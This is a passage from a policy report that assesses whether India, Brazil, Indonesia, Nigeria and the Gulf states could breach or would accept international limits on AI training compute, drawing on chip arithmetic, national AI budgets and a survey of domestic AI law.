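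Part of the gap with GLM-4.5-Air may come from design. Sarvam 105B uses only about 10 billion of its 106 billion parameters for each piece of text, fewer than the Chinese model uses, which makes it cheaper to run. It scored higher than GLM-4.5-Air on a group of tests of multi-step tasks, 25 to 21, but solved only 1.5% of a hard set of programming and computer-use problems, against 20.5% for GLM-4.5-Air. It also tended to give wrong answers when it should have declined to answer.

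Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, has the highest current score, 65, on a later version of the index that uses different tests. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam* shows no result for Sarvam 105B on that version, so the difference between 18 and 65 does not measure how far behind India is. Comparing Sarvam 105B with models of the same size is fairer, and suggests that its team is competent but has not caught up with the better open-weight developers.

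As a rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per active parameter per token (a word or part of one). If Sarvam used 10 trillion tokens, which is an assumption, training its model took about 6 × 10^23 operations. That would be just under the training limit of 10^24 in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, but 60 times the level at which the draft requires approval and monitoring. India would therefore have a direct interest in the terms of such a treaty, even though its best-known model is far from the frontier.

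### What 35,000 chips could train

In late 2025 the United States licensed the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two Gulf companies. Suppose that each chip can perform about 5 × 10^15 operations a second at 8-bit precision, a fast but coarse form of arithmetic, and that a training run achieves 40% of that speed. The cluster then performs

35,000 × 5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 7 × 10^19 operations a second.

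At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 1.4 million seconds, or 17 days. With 16-bit arithmetic, which is half as fast, the run would take about 33 days. The next table applies the 8-bit assumptions to other amounts of training compute.

| Training compute | Time on 35,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 4 hours | 64 |
| 10^25 | 1.7 days | 640 |
| 10^26 | 17 days | 6,400 |
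| 1.5 × 10^27 | 248 days | 96,000 |

A cluster of 35,000 chips is small by current standards. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) lists a power draw of 1,400 watts for the most powerful chip it compares, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips. On those figures, the cluster would need about 100 megawatts, and a one-gigawatt site could hold ten times as many chips.

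Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of Anthropic's Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, counting the later stages of training as well as the first. A cluster the size of one Gulf licence could perform as many operations as were used for any one of these models in less than three weeks.

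The strongest models may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Claude Fable could have used more without contradicting the statement, and considered 3 × 10^26 as a possible figure. That would take the same cluster about 50 days. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's next large model will need 1.5 × 10^27, which would take the cluster most of a year. On that guess, a state that bought 35,000 chips and then stopped buying would soon be unable to match the largest training runs, but could still easily exceed a limit of 10^26.

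The 6,400 chips needed to reach 10^26 operations in three months equal about 16,000 H100s, or roughly 0.04% of the world total estimated above. Shares of world computing power can therefore be misleading, because even a small share can be enough for a run of this size. The United States could keep three-quarters of the world's AI chips, and the remaining quarter would still be enough for hundreds of such runs if the owners could connect the chips in large clusters.

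### Why chips do not make a frontier developer

The final training run is a small part of a leading developer's computing costs. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). The 17-day run above uses about 14 million chip-hours. Even at an assumed price of $10 per chip-hour, it would cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of that total. Much of the rest goes to serving paying customers, but developers also run many experiments to find out which designs are worth training at full size.

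Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone used 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, counting research, training and serving customers. All the countries outside the United States and China together have about 18%. So even if India and the Gulf monarchies pooled their chips, they would probably have less computing power than OpenAI.

A country that can afford the chips also needs effective training methods. Kaplan describes two stages of training. A model first learns to predict text, then learns through reinforcement learning to solve scientific problems, write code and act as a useful assistant. The second stage needs large collections of tasks with reliable ways of grading the answers, and developers rarely publish theirs. A newcomer could match the scale of a Claude training run and still get a much weaker model, because Anthropic gets more capability from each computing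 operation.

Leading AI developers increasingly use AI in their own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much of this work AI performs, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month. A developer in Riyadh or Bengaluru can pay for the models these labs release, but not for the stronger ones they keep internal, and it can lose access to the released models if the US government objects.

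These obstacles do more to keep countries from reaching the frontier than to keep them within a training limit. A compute threshold counts operations, so even an inefficient run that produces a mediocre model can breach it. An agreement could survive a wasteful run of 10^26 operations in the Gulf if the resulting model were years behind the frontier. But the superpowers might not know that at the time, and either might resume its own training in response.

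### Downloads and cheaper training

Most states will get advanced AI without training it themselves. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's combined measure of hacking and other cyber skills, scores as well as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. A government can download such a model and run it on a few chips. Serving a whole population takes many more chips, but an intelligence agency or a criminal group does not need to serve that many users.

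A limit on training does not affect these users, because they train nothing. Developers can also adapt someone else's weights, as Sarvam did when it built its previous model, Sarvam M, from the French company Mistral's Mistral Small. Sarvam M scored only 8, so adapting weights does not guarantee a good model, but it lets a developer add skills with a small fraction of the original training compute. A threshold that counts only the new operations would not cover the adapted model.

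Better training methods also weaken compute thresholds, because they let developers train capable models with less compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss highly capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had supported 10^26 as a starting point for California's law, but since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. Based on the figures above, a three-month run at the lower threshold would need 640 chips instead of 6,400, and a university consortium or a mid-sized cloud company could own that many.

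backslashN considers the disclosure bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on monitoring chips. Some of those proposals would let developers publish better training methods because they assume inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less computing power than the planners thought, smaller unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another participant in the discussion concluded that secret projects would be easier and a pause would be correspondingly shorter.

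Nesov answered that it depends on how much computing power the more dangerous capabilities require. If Fable took 3 × 10^26 operations and new methods have since made training three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 to match it. That much computing would be hard for Nigeria or Indonesia to obtain, though not for the Emirates. Also, only developers who know the new methods benefit from them, and at present those are mostly American laboratories. If the methods spread and efficiency keeps improving at even the slowest rate Barnett cites, a factor of three a year, then in two years about 700 chips could do the work of the 6,400.

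Regulators could use measures other than operations. McCandlish wants rules to consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories pause at agreed levels of "loss", a measure of how well a model predicts text, until they can understand and monitor their systems well enough. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but noted that loss does not capture the second stage of training. Measuring loss also requires access to the model, whereas satellites and electricity records can reveal a large data centre. Such limits suit an agreement among a few cooperative laboratories better than one that must detect breaches in a country that refuses inspectors.

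Open weights also give the superpowers a form of control that doesn't require middle-income countries to sign a treaty. Chinese and American developers produce most of the best downloadable models, so if China and the United States stopped the publication of new ones, everyone who depends on them would progress more slowly. But copies already in circulation would remain, and the halt would give other states a stronger reason to train their own models, which is what a treaty would be trying to limit.

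### Which states could break a limit

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are the strongest candidates among the six for a training run of 10^26 operations. Both have the money, and both have licences for enough chips. It is less certain that their governments could order such a run, because American companies own or operate some of the hardware and the licences carry security conditions. The governments could perhaps seize the machines without American cooperation, but repairing and replacing them would be harder.

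India comes next. One of its developers has trained a large model from scratch on publicly supported computing power, and a government of India's size could afford 6,400 modern chips. But if the estimate for Sarvam 105B is roughly right, India's largest documented training run would have to grow more than a hundredfold to reach 10^26. India could break a limit of 10^24 almost immediately.

Sixty-four chips running for three months would be enough to reach that lower level, and organisations in Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria could buy or rent that many, so the list of capable countries has no clear end. But there is little sign that any of these organisations is trying to train a frontier model, and a treaty with a limit of 10^24 would affect them mainly by requiring inspections of ordinary research computers.

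The Emirates are also the leading host for other countries' training. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) rank them alongside the United States as the top data-centre locations, largely because big projects move fastest there. They estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. India ranks fifth and would rise to second if it built a year faster. A host can refuse permission for a site or admit inspectors to it, so its consent is useful to a treaty even when it has no developers of its own.

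Brazil might also become a host for data centres, with 2.5 gigawatts announced, but it will need more than cheap electricity. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) models trade in computing power among 85 countries and finds that production costs differ by only 12–20%, because every country pays world prices for the chips. Buyers care more about stable regulation, enforceable data rules, finance and political alignment with the seller. A non-aligned state may therefore lose customers from one bloc by keeping its ties to the other.

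Indonesia and Nigeria matter for now mainly as markets and votes. In each of Nigeria, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, more than 80% of employees say they use AI at work at least semi-regularly, compared with 58% worldwide. The national share of users is probably lower in Nigeria and India, because such surveys cover employees and much of the workforce there is in informal work. Even so, companies that ignored these governments' conditions could lose many users.

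## The strategies of India, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria

Governments that could break a limit on AI training may not want to, and even those far from being able to may want a say in where it is set. National AI strategies are the most direct evidence of what governments want, but officials write them partly to attract investors, and stating an aim does not commit a government to pursuing it. Where a government's budgets and purchases suggest different priorities, they are probably better evidence.

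In November 2023 all four governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At home, their officials write mostly about growth, public services and dependence on foreign technology.

### India

NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy institute, released a national AI strategy in 2018 that tied AI to inclusive growth and public services. India's main programme today is the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a Fudan University report on AI governance in developing countries, lists the mission's seven parts: computing power, applications, datasets, foundation models (general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks), skills, finance for start-ups, and "Safe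 and Trusted AI".

Computing power receives the largest share of the Mission's budget, about 45.6 billion of 103.7 billion rupees. Safe and Trusted AI receives about 0.2 billion, or 0.2%. Testing a model costs far less than training one, so this small share doesn't prove indifference to safety. But it amounts to only about $2.5 million over five years, which is enough for a modest research programme but not for regular tests of every leading model.

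The government has spent more slowly than it announced. It budgeted 5.5 billion rupees for the Mission in the year to March 2025 and later cut this to 1.7 billion. It then allocated 20 billion for the following year and 10 billion for the year to March 2027. Even if the ministry spends both allocations in full, it will have used less than a third of the five-year budget after three years.

By August 2026, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026), the government had selected 20 proposals for Indian foundation models, 12 of them for large models that handle images or sound as well as text. It had also granted 237 projects a total of 9.3 million chip-hours at subsidised prices. Cai and Guan count more than 38,000 chips in the Mission, so the grant equals about ten days' use of all of them. The model builders may have separate allocations, but a single training run of 10^26 operations would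 take about 14 million chip-hours on newer chips, more than all 237 projects received. Spreading chips this widely helps universities and start-ups but is poorly suited to training frontier models.

In July 2026 India's cabinet approved 1.27 trillion rupees for the second phase of its domestic semiconductor programme, about twelve times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission. The government said the programme would support growth, strengthen national security through resilient supply chains and help establish technological leadership (*Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore*, Business Today, 2026). These sums suggest that ministers worry more about relying on foreign suppliers than about what AI models might do.

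For now India depends on those suppliers. American companies designed nearly all the chips that the Mission offers, and Cai and Guan describe India's dependence on foreign high-end chips and foundation models as acute. India also uses some Chinese models. In January 2025 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India would host DeepSeek's open-weight models on Indian servers, which would keep users' data in the country.

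At about the same time, Vaishnaw announced an AI Safety Institute. It coordinates universities and research institutes, which do most of the technical work on subjects such as bias, deepfakes and testing methods. It is a research body with no regulatory powers, so it can't require a developer to submit a model or delay a release.

The AI governance guidelines that India's IT ministry published in November 2025 treat safety mainly as a condition for trust, because people won't use systems they fear. Their first principle is that trust is the foundation of AI adoption. Another, titled "Innovation over Restraint", puts responsible innovation before caution, other things being equal. The guidelines also list loss of control among the risks, along with malicious use, bias and threats to national security, and recommend a national database of AI incidents. They propose no cap on training, and the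 ministry saw no need for a separate AI law at that stage.

India could join a scheme for sharing incident reports or for joint testing without changing any of this policy. A training limit would be harder to reconcile with it. The guidelines don't rule one out, but a ministry that prefers innovation to restraint in its domestic policy would need a strong reason to accept an international limit.

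One reason might be to gain a say in writing the rules. NeGD's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*, a post on an Indian government site, describes a session on safety coordination at the 2026 India AI Impact Summit. Ministers, officials of multilateral bodies and safety experts discussed how developing economies could shape safety standards together and stop being "rule-takers". The post carries a disclaimer that it may not reflect official policy, so it shows only what the hosts were willing to discuss.

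Indian governments describe their foreign policy as strategic autonomy, meaning the freedom to work with every major power on India's own terms. India stayed out of WAICO, the body China proposed. The Week's opinion article *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) suggests security concerns and geopolitical alignment as possible reasons, but this is conjecture. Strategic autonomy could have justified joining as easily as staying out. Negotiators can expect India to resist pressure to choose a side, but they cannot predict from this policy which agreements it will sign.

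### Brazil

Brazil's national AI plan, the Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial (PBIA), covers 2024 to 2028 and announces R$23.03 billion, about $4 billion at 2024 exchange rates. According to *Plano Brasileiro de IA*, a set of official slides, the plan's long-term actions aim for technological sovereignty, a competitive economy and the responsible use of AI, while other actions are meant to solve specific public problems quickly.

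*Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*, a science ministry presentation, records a broad consultation, with six workshops, 300 participants from 117 institutions and 289 written proposals. Serpro's *IA em Ação promove debate sobre o Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial* reports that Eliana Azambuja, an official at the ministry, said people often associate AI with fake news and lost jobs, so the planners had tried to think about how it could solve national problems. Brazilians already face these risks in daily life, and the plan responds to them partly by showing what AI is good for.

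The headline figure is partly a forecast. *Plano IA para o Bem de Todos* (2024), the ministry's presentation of the plan, divides it by source:

| Source of money | R$ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Credit from public lenders and funds | 12.72 | 55% |
| Grants from the national science fund (FNDCT) | 5.57 | 24% |
| Federal budget | 2.90 | 13% |
| Private sector | 1.06 | 5% |
| State companies | 0.43 | 2% |
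| Other | 0.36 | 2% |

More than half of the plan's funding is credit, which will be used only if companies and other borrowers apply for it, and they have to repay it. The federal budget's share has to be confirmed every year. The plan could therefore shrink without being cancelled if borrowing falls or Congress is hostile to it.

The plan allocates R$13.79 billion to business innovation and R$103 million to regulation and governance, or 0.45% of the total. That is about twice the share India gives to Safe and Trusted AI, though Brazil's category is wider. In a Brazilian government list of the plan's actions, R$9.1 billion goes to AI for the country's industrial policy, R$40 million to a national centre for algorithmic transparency and trustworthy AI, R$12 million to an observatory to follow AI in Brazil, and R$500,000 to guides to responsible AI. The national centre is the closest thing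 in the plan to an AI safety institute, but its name suggests a focus on how automated decisions treat people, which overlaps only a little with the risk of losing control of a powerful model.

Brazil's purchases show how it hedges. In August 2026 Lula was expected to spend R$2 billion on two AI supercomputers, one American and one Chinese (Jornal de Brasília, *Lula muda planos e deve gastar R$ 2 bi em dois supercomputadores*, 2026). Eight days later the government announced a larger package. Inversor Latam's *Brasil anunció una inversión de 2.300 millones de reales en IA* (2026) puts it at R$2.3 billion, with R$1 billion for a supercomputer in Rio Grande do Norte and R$1.3 billion for a facility in Rio de Janeiro in partnership with the Chinese companies Huawei and iFlytek. Other outlets' totals range from R$2.2 billion (Diário de Notícias, *Brasil anuncia pacote de 375 milhões para desenvolver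 IA e supercomputador*) to R$2.5 billion (Jornal de Brasília, *Governo anuncia R$ 2,5 bi para IA, com supercomputador no RN*, 2026). The second of these reports also mentions chip development.

Brazil's government expects the new supercomputer to rank among the ten most powerful in the world. It also plans a "Brazilian Cloud" and, according to InfoMoney's *Brasil terá supercomputador entre os 10 maiores do mundo* (2026), a partnership with China to develop new AI models. Brazil is working with Huawei and iFlytek, to which the United States has restricted exports since 2019. This makes Brazil less dependent on American suppliers and more dependent on Chinese ones, at some risk of displeasing the United States. If Brazil and China do train models together, inspectors under a future treaty would have to deal with a project accountable to two governments.

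Funding remained unsettled after the package was announced. In September 2026, Strickland and Borges still described infrastructure as an obstacle to digital sovereignty in *Infraestrutura ainda é desafio para soberania digital* (2026). A monitoring group must report on the plan's progress every year, and a Senate committee prepared its own evaluation of national AI policy in December 2025, with Senado Federal's *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) as its work plan. These reviews are a better measure of progress than the launch figures because they can compare what ministries promised with what they paid for.

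Brazil has also used tax relief to attract data centres. In September 2025 the government created a scheme called Redata by provisional measure, a decree that lapses unless Congress confirms it. The scheme suspended federal taxes on data-centre equipment for operators that reserved part of their capacity for the Brazilian market, used clean energy and invested in Brazilian research. This was a small case of granting access in return for conditions, but the government did not ask for information about the models that tenants would train.

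In his speeches, Lula presents AI mainly as a problem of concentrated power. At the UN General Assembly in September 2024, he warned of an "oligopoly of knowledge" held by a few people and companies in even fewer countries. He called for intergovernmental AI governance in which every state has a seat. At the BRICS summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, he said AI must not become a privilege of a few countries or a tool of manipulation for billionaires.

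This view gives Brazil a reason to support limits on the largest developers, which are the companies that Lula criticises. It also gives Brazil a reason to reject the plan by Scher and colleagues, in which the United States and China would form the first executive council. If those two governments wrote the rules and the cap kept their companies in the lead, Brazil's government would see it as making the oligopoly permanent.

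Lula, the plan's sponsor, won re-election in October 2026 with 51.79% of the valid votes in the runoff and begins a new term on 5 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026). In his speech, he promised stronger digital regulation, linked it to foreign interference through digital platforms, and said that Brazil is no one's backyard. His opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, rejected the result and asked for its annulment, as PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026) also reported. The speech suggests that Lula will continue to treat digital rules as a defence of sovereignty and aim them first at social media. He will need a conservative Congress to approve any new rules and the plan's yearly budget.

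### Indonesia

Indonesia's national AI strategy runs from 2020 to 2045 and makes AI part of the country's long-term plans for development, government services and industry. In August 2025 the communications ministry published a draft roadmap for carrying out the strategy and draft guidelines on AI ethics. Under the roadmap, the country would train 100,000 AI specialists a year and build up domestic computing power.

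To pay for its AI strategy, Indonesia proposed a "sovereign AI fund" between 2027 and 2029, with the state investment fund Danantara as its likely manager. The proposal did not include the fund's size. Indonesia is therefore at an earlier stage than India or Brazil, which have announced totals that can be compared with yearly budgets. A Danantara fund would also have to earn a return, which favours data centres and commercial services over safety research that has no paying customers.

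Private and foreign companies have moved faster than the state. Microsoft pledged $1.7 billion in 2024 for cloud and AI infrastructure in Indonesia. Two Indonesian companies, Indosat and GoTo, released Sahabat-AI, a family of open-weight models from Google and Meta adapted for Indonesian and regional languages. Indonesia's domestic models therefore depend on American developers continuing to publish weights, or on Chinese developers doing so in their place.

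When Indonesia became a founding member of WAICO in July 2026, officials gave their reasons for dealing with China. Airlangga Hartarto, the coordinating minister for economic affairs, signed the agreement on President Prabowo Subianto's orders. Airlangga said Indonesia needed to be directly involved in global AI governance so that AI develops in a "healthy, beneficial, safe, and equitable manner", according to the Indonesian news agency ANTARA. He also spoke of bridging the global AI divide and of benefits for developing countries that want to grow faster.

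Safety is only one of four qualities named in the stated goal, and none of the reasons that ANTARA reported concerns catastrophic risk or limits on frontier models. The fact that an economics minister signed suggests that the government treated membership as a matter of development and of having a seat. Membership requires very little of Indonesia, and nothing in Airlangga's reasons would prevent the country from joining an American or UN-led body as well.

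Indonesia may find it harder to carry out safety rules than to agree to them. Cai and Guan point to uneven infrastructure across the archipelago and a gap between what regulators are supposed to do and what they can enforce. These problems matter less for an agreement to share information than for one that requires inspectors in every data centre.

### Nigeria

Nigeria published a draft national AI strategy in August 2024. Cai and Guan describe its main purposes as inclusive growth and better public services, and say it closely links AI to the digital economy, start-ups and the capacity to regulate. Responsible and ethical AI is one of the draft's main themes, and the draft addresses safety as part of making AI useful and acceptable to Nigerians.

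Nigeria's AI strategy has much less funding than those of the other three countries. When the government brought together experts to work on the strategy in April 2024, it announced $3.5 million in initial funding from partners including UN agencies, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Ghana, which has a far smaller population, has since announced a $250 million national AI centre. Nigeria could raise more money later, but its first funds came largely from aid bodies and from companies whose products it may eventually want to regulate.

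Nigeria's government nevertheless released an open-weight language model, N-ATLAS, in September 2025. It developed the model with a Nigerian company, Awarri, starting from Meta's Llama. N-ATLAS covers Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English, which foreign developers have less commercial reason to serve well. Nigeria can also contribute to joint testing, because its developers now have speech and text data that could reveal failures in languages that American and Chinese testers rarely check.

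The lack of computing power is a much bigger obstacle. Cai and Guan count about 28 data centres in Nigeria and estimate that building one costs up to $15 million per megawatt. At that price, a facility for a 100-megawatt cluster like those licensed to the Gulf companies would cost about $1.5 billion, excluding chips. Electricity is unreliable, and only about 41% of the population uses the internet. Renting from a foreign cloud provider is the sensible choice for most Nigerian developers, even though it leaves them exposed to decisions by the US government or the provider.

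Cai and Guan compare this dependence to conditional lending. A company or aid agency that supplies technical help may also bring its own data standards, governance rules and contracts that are hard to leave. This has some benefit for safety, because a cloud provider's checks on dangerous uses then apply in Nigeria without a treaty. But the Nigerian government has little influence over those checks, and it may see later requests for safety cooperation as more conditions imposed from outside.

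Nigeria belongs to a group of states whose governments, according to Cai and Guan, accept that AI has risks but resist narrowing AI governance to frontier safety and costly compliance. It is the clearest case of a country where safety is seen as a rich-country concern. These governments reason that strict early rules would burden local companies before there is much to regulate. However, Cai and Guan are describing the group as a whole, and Nigeria signed the Bletchley Declaration, which shows that its government has been willing to discuss safety. A cap on frontier training would not affect Nigerian developers at present, so the government is more likely to object to an agenda that contains only the cap than to the cap itself.

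Nigeria's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics works on research and adoption, but it is not a dedicated safety institute. None of the four countries was among the ten founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. Kenya and Singapore were founding members, so neither low income nor the lack of a frontier developer explains why the four were absent.

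### Does the Fudan typology fit?

Cai and Guan classify developing countries by their AI capability and their government's priorities. They assess capability in infrastructure, research, capital, skills and regulatory institutions, and use hard data from at least two or three of these areas to place each country in a low, medium or medium-high tier. They omit a "high" tier because virtually no developing country comes close to the United States or China in all five areas. They then judge the government's priorities from its strategies, draft laws, budgets and foreign partnerships, and check the two assessments against each other.

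In one typology, India, Brazil, the UAE and Saudi Arabia are "sovereignty-shaping" because they have the markets, money or diplomatic weight to promote their own rules. Most African Union states, including Nigeria, are "development-first" and treat AI governance as part of development policy. The South-East Asian association ASEAN, whose core members include Indonesia, is "rule-balancing" because it uses non-binding regional guidelines to stay flexible between American, Chinese and European rules. Small states such as Fiji are "external-embedding" because they mostly adopt rules from the EU, UNESCO or regional bodies.

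The table gives some of Cai and Guan's data. A rank of 1 is the best. The readiness index covers 195 governments and the innovation index 133 economies.

| Country | Type | Government AI readiness rank | Innovation rank | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Sovereignty-shaping | 15 | 47 | 60 |
| UAE | Sovereignty-shaping | 19 | 32 | 57 |
| Brazil | Sovereignty-shaping | 22 | 50 | 214 |
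| India | Sovereignty-shaping | 27 | 39 | 296 |
| South Africa | Sovereignty-shaping | 65 | 69 | 64 |
| Mexico | Sovereignty-shaping | 77 | 56 | 65 |
| Indonesia | Rule-balancing | 46 | 54 | 198 |
| Kenya | Development-first | 68 | 96 | 19 |
| Nigeria | Development-first | 70 | 113 | 28 |

Cai and Guan argue that capability is the main explanation for the types and that a pronounced gap separates the two stronger types from the others. The innovation ranks support this for Nigeria and Kenya, but the readiness ranks do not, since Mexico ranks below both. Counts of data centres are even weaker evidence because they ignore size. Indonesia has more than three times as many as the Emirates, which have announced some of the largest sites in the world.

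Indonesia is the hardest of the four cases to place. It is in a different group from South Africa and Mexico because it belongs to ASEAN, not because it lacks capability, since it does better than both on all three measures in the table. Yet the proposal for a sovereign AI fund fits a sovereignty-shaping state, and Indonesia signed the WAICO agreement in its own name. Cai and Guan allow that Indonesia may fit more than one type, which is fair, but too many such exceptions would leave their scheme unable to make predictions.

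Nigeria fits better because its stated aims are about development and its resources are small, though N-ATLAS shows that a government that puts development first can also want its own AI model.

Cai and Guan place India and Brazil in the same type and subtype. They call the subtype "agenda-shaping" because the two governments seek influence through rules and public goods, whereas the Gulf monarchies seek it through capital and computing power. The description matches what Indian and Brazilian officials say, but it does not predict how their governments deal with China. Brazil signed the WAICO agreement and chose Huawei as a partner, while India stayed out of the agreement and is spending heavily on chip factories at home. This difference matters more than their shared language of sovereignty for estimating which countries are likely to join a safety agreement.

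One possible orientation in Cai and Guan's typology is "safety-compliance", meaning EU-style risk tiers, human rights and data protection. They find it mostly in weaker states that copy outside rules. They call it rare among more capable states, which they say generally move on to shaping rules of their own. If they are right, countries become less willing to accept outside safety rules as they gain capability.

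The evidence for this is thin. Cai and Guan classify countries at one moment, so they have not tracked whether any state's position changed as it became more capable. The result also follows partly from the labels, because they count a capable state that drafts its own safety law as shaping rules rather than complying with them. A state can refuse to import rules and still write its own. Brazil is one of the most capable countries in the sample, and its Senate has passed a risk-based AI bill that borrows from European ideas. None of the orientations is about catastrophic risk from frontier models, so the typology can't show which governments would support limits on those models.

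The report's origin is also relevant, because Fudan's centre for AI governance presented it at the Shanghai conference where China launched WAICO. Its central recommendation, that rich states should provide capability as well as representation, suits China's case for the new body. But Cai and Guan also warn that some of China's partners, namely India, Brazil and the Gulf states, pursue their own industrial advantage and are "not necessarily faithful agents" of poorer countries.

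### Technology as the price of agreement

Cai and Guan doubt that developing countries will form a third bloc between the United States and China. They expect looser cooperation on affordable computing power, open models, data in local languages and AI for public services. All four governments have funded or promised work on at least one of these. To win their support for a safety agreement, a negotiator would probably have to offer something from the same list.

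Some of these offers would help safety directly. Cai and Guan recommend that regions recognise one another's testing tools and regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision. They also want an international fund to build AI skills and institutions. Regulators in Lagos or Jakarta would be more useful to an incident-reporting scheme if they could evaluate models themselves.

In *Bridging the AI Divide*, Mukherjee explicitly links safety and technology for the BRICS countries, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. He proposes a scientific panel on AI risks and opportunities, based in the Global South, and a shared computing hub that the members and their development bank would finance. He also proposes joint principles for safe, ethical and sovereign AI. No government has to follow these think-tank proposals, but they would give poorer members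 a practical reason to attend safety meetings. The hub would also be a new place to train models, so an agreement on training limits would have to include it.

The demand for open models is harder to reconcile with a safety agreement. Sahabat-AI and N-ATLAS both exist because Google or Meta published model weights. If the superpowers agreed to stop publishing the weights of the most capable models, Indonesia and Nigeria would be among the countries that lost access to them, under an agreement they had not negotiated. An exemption for smaller models might be enough for now, since neither project needed the weights of a frontier model.

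The remote access to computing power that Barnett proposes would not be a hardship for many researchers in these countries. The 237 Indian projects already use subsidised chips that belong to someone else. But ministers who approve a semiconductor budget twelve times the size of the AI budget are paying for protection against a supplier refusing to supply them. Remote access doesn't provide that protection unless the supplier also gives up the power to cut them off.

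## Domestic law and public opinion

A government can keep an international promise about AI only if its officials have the legal power to carry it out. To share incident reports, it needs a rule requiring someone to report incidents. To enforce a limit on training, it needs the power to inspect data centres and punish violators. Signing a treaty does not always create these powers. Nigeria's constitution gives a treaty the force of law only when the National Assembly enacts it, and Brazil's Congress must approve treaties before they bind the country. A country's existing laws therefore indicate how much legal work would remain after it signed.

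### A map of twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They looked for four kinds of duty:

- assessing risks serious enough to disrupt a whole sector or cause grave harm
- evaluating models, or verifying what developers say about them
- obeying prohibitions, with some means of detecting breaches
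- reporting serious incidents after they happen

The team included a document if it defined general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI), or if its rules responded to risks specific to such models. They found 101. They generally treated each relevant section as one provision and recorded who had to act, how strongly the duty was worded, and whether the document was binding. They recorded an absence only after completing a standard search and sending the results for that jurisdiction to an outside expert. This produced 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences.

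Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas. (The number falls to fifteen if Germany's count excludes EU law, which applies there directly.) But only 85 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18, while ten jurisdictions have none. Most of the other provisions are recommendations, government plans or clauses in bills that have not passed.

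The gap between activity and legal force is clearest in evaluation. Of 136 provisions on testing or checking AI, six are binding, and 90 allow or require organisations to assess themselves. Eleven jurisdictions have set up a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Schwab and colleagues conclude that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, although their detailed results also count an article of South Korea's AI law as a binding evaluation provision that applies to developers. On either count, no middle-income country in the sample imposes such a duty.

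The prohibitions would be of limited use to negotiators who want to ban dangerous capabilities. Ninety of the 127 forbid a use of AI, 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid a harmful outcome. Only one concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking. More than half don't indicate who would notice a breach.

A cap on training would have even less existing law to build on. Only the EU and South Korea attach duties to a model's training compute. South Korea's threshold, 10^26 operations, is ten times the EU's and applies only to models that also meet two other conditions. India, Brazil or Nigeria would need a new kind of law to enforce a cap, though the lack of one today doesn't mean their governments would refuse to write it.

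The EU was always likely to score well in these results because the four areas and their definitions come largely from EU law, the OECD and the G7. Counting provisions also gives twenty weak clauses more weight than one strong clause, even though the strong one can matter more. The analysis excludes defence and national security law, which might already give a government powers to inspect a data centre or seize its chips.

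### What six of these countries require

The table summarises Schwab and colleagues' results for six countries in their sample, which leaves out Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.

| Country | Areas covered, out of four | Binding provisions in force | Incident-reporting provisions | General AI law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 4 | 18 | 4, three of them in a bill | Bill before the lower house |
| India | 4 | 1 | 5 | None; guidelines only |
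| UAE | 3 | 2, both in a Dubai free zone | 0 | None |
| Kenya | 4 | 0 | 1 | Bill in committee |
| Nigeria | 2 | 0 | 0 | Bill in committee |
| South Africa | 0 | 0 | 0 | None; draft policy withdrawn in April 2026 |

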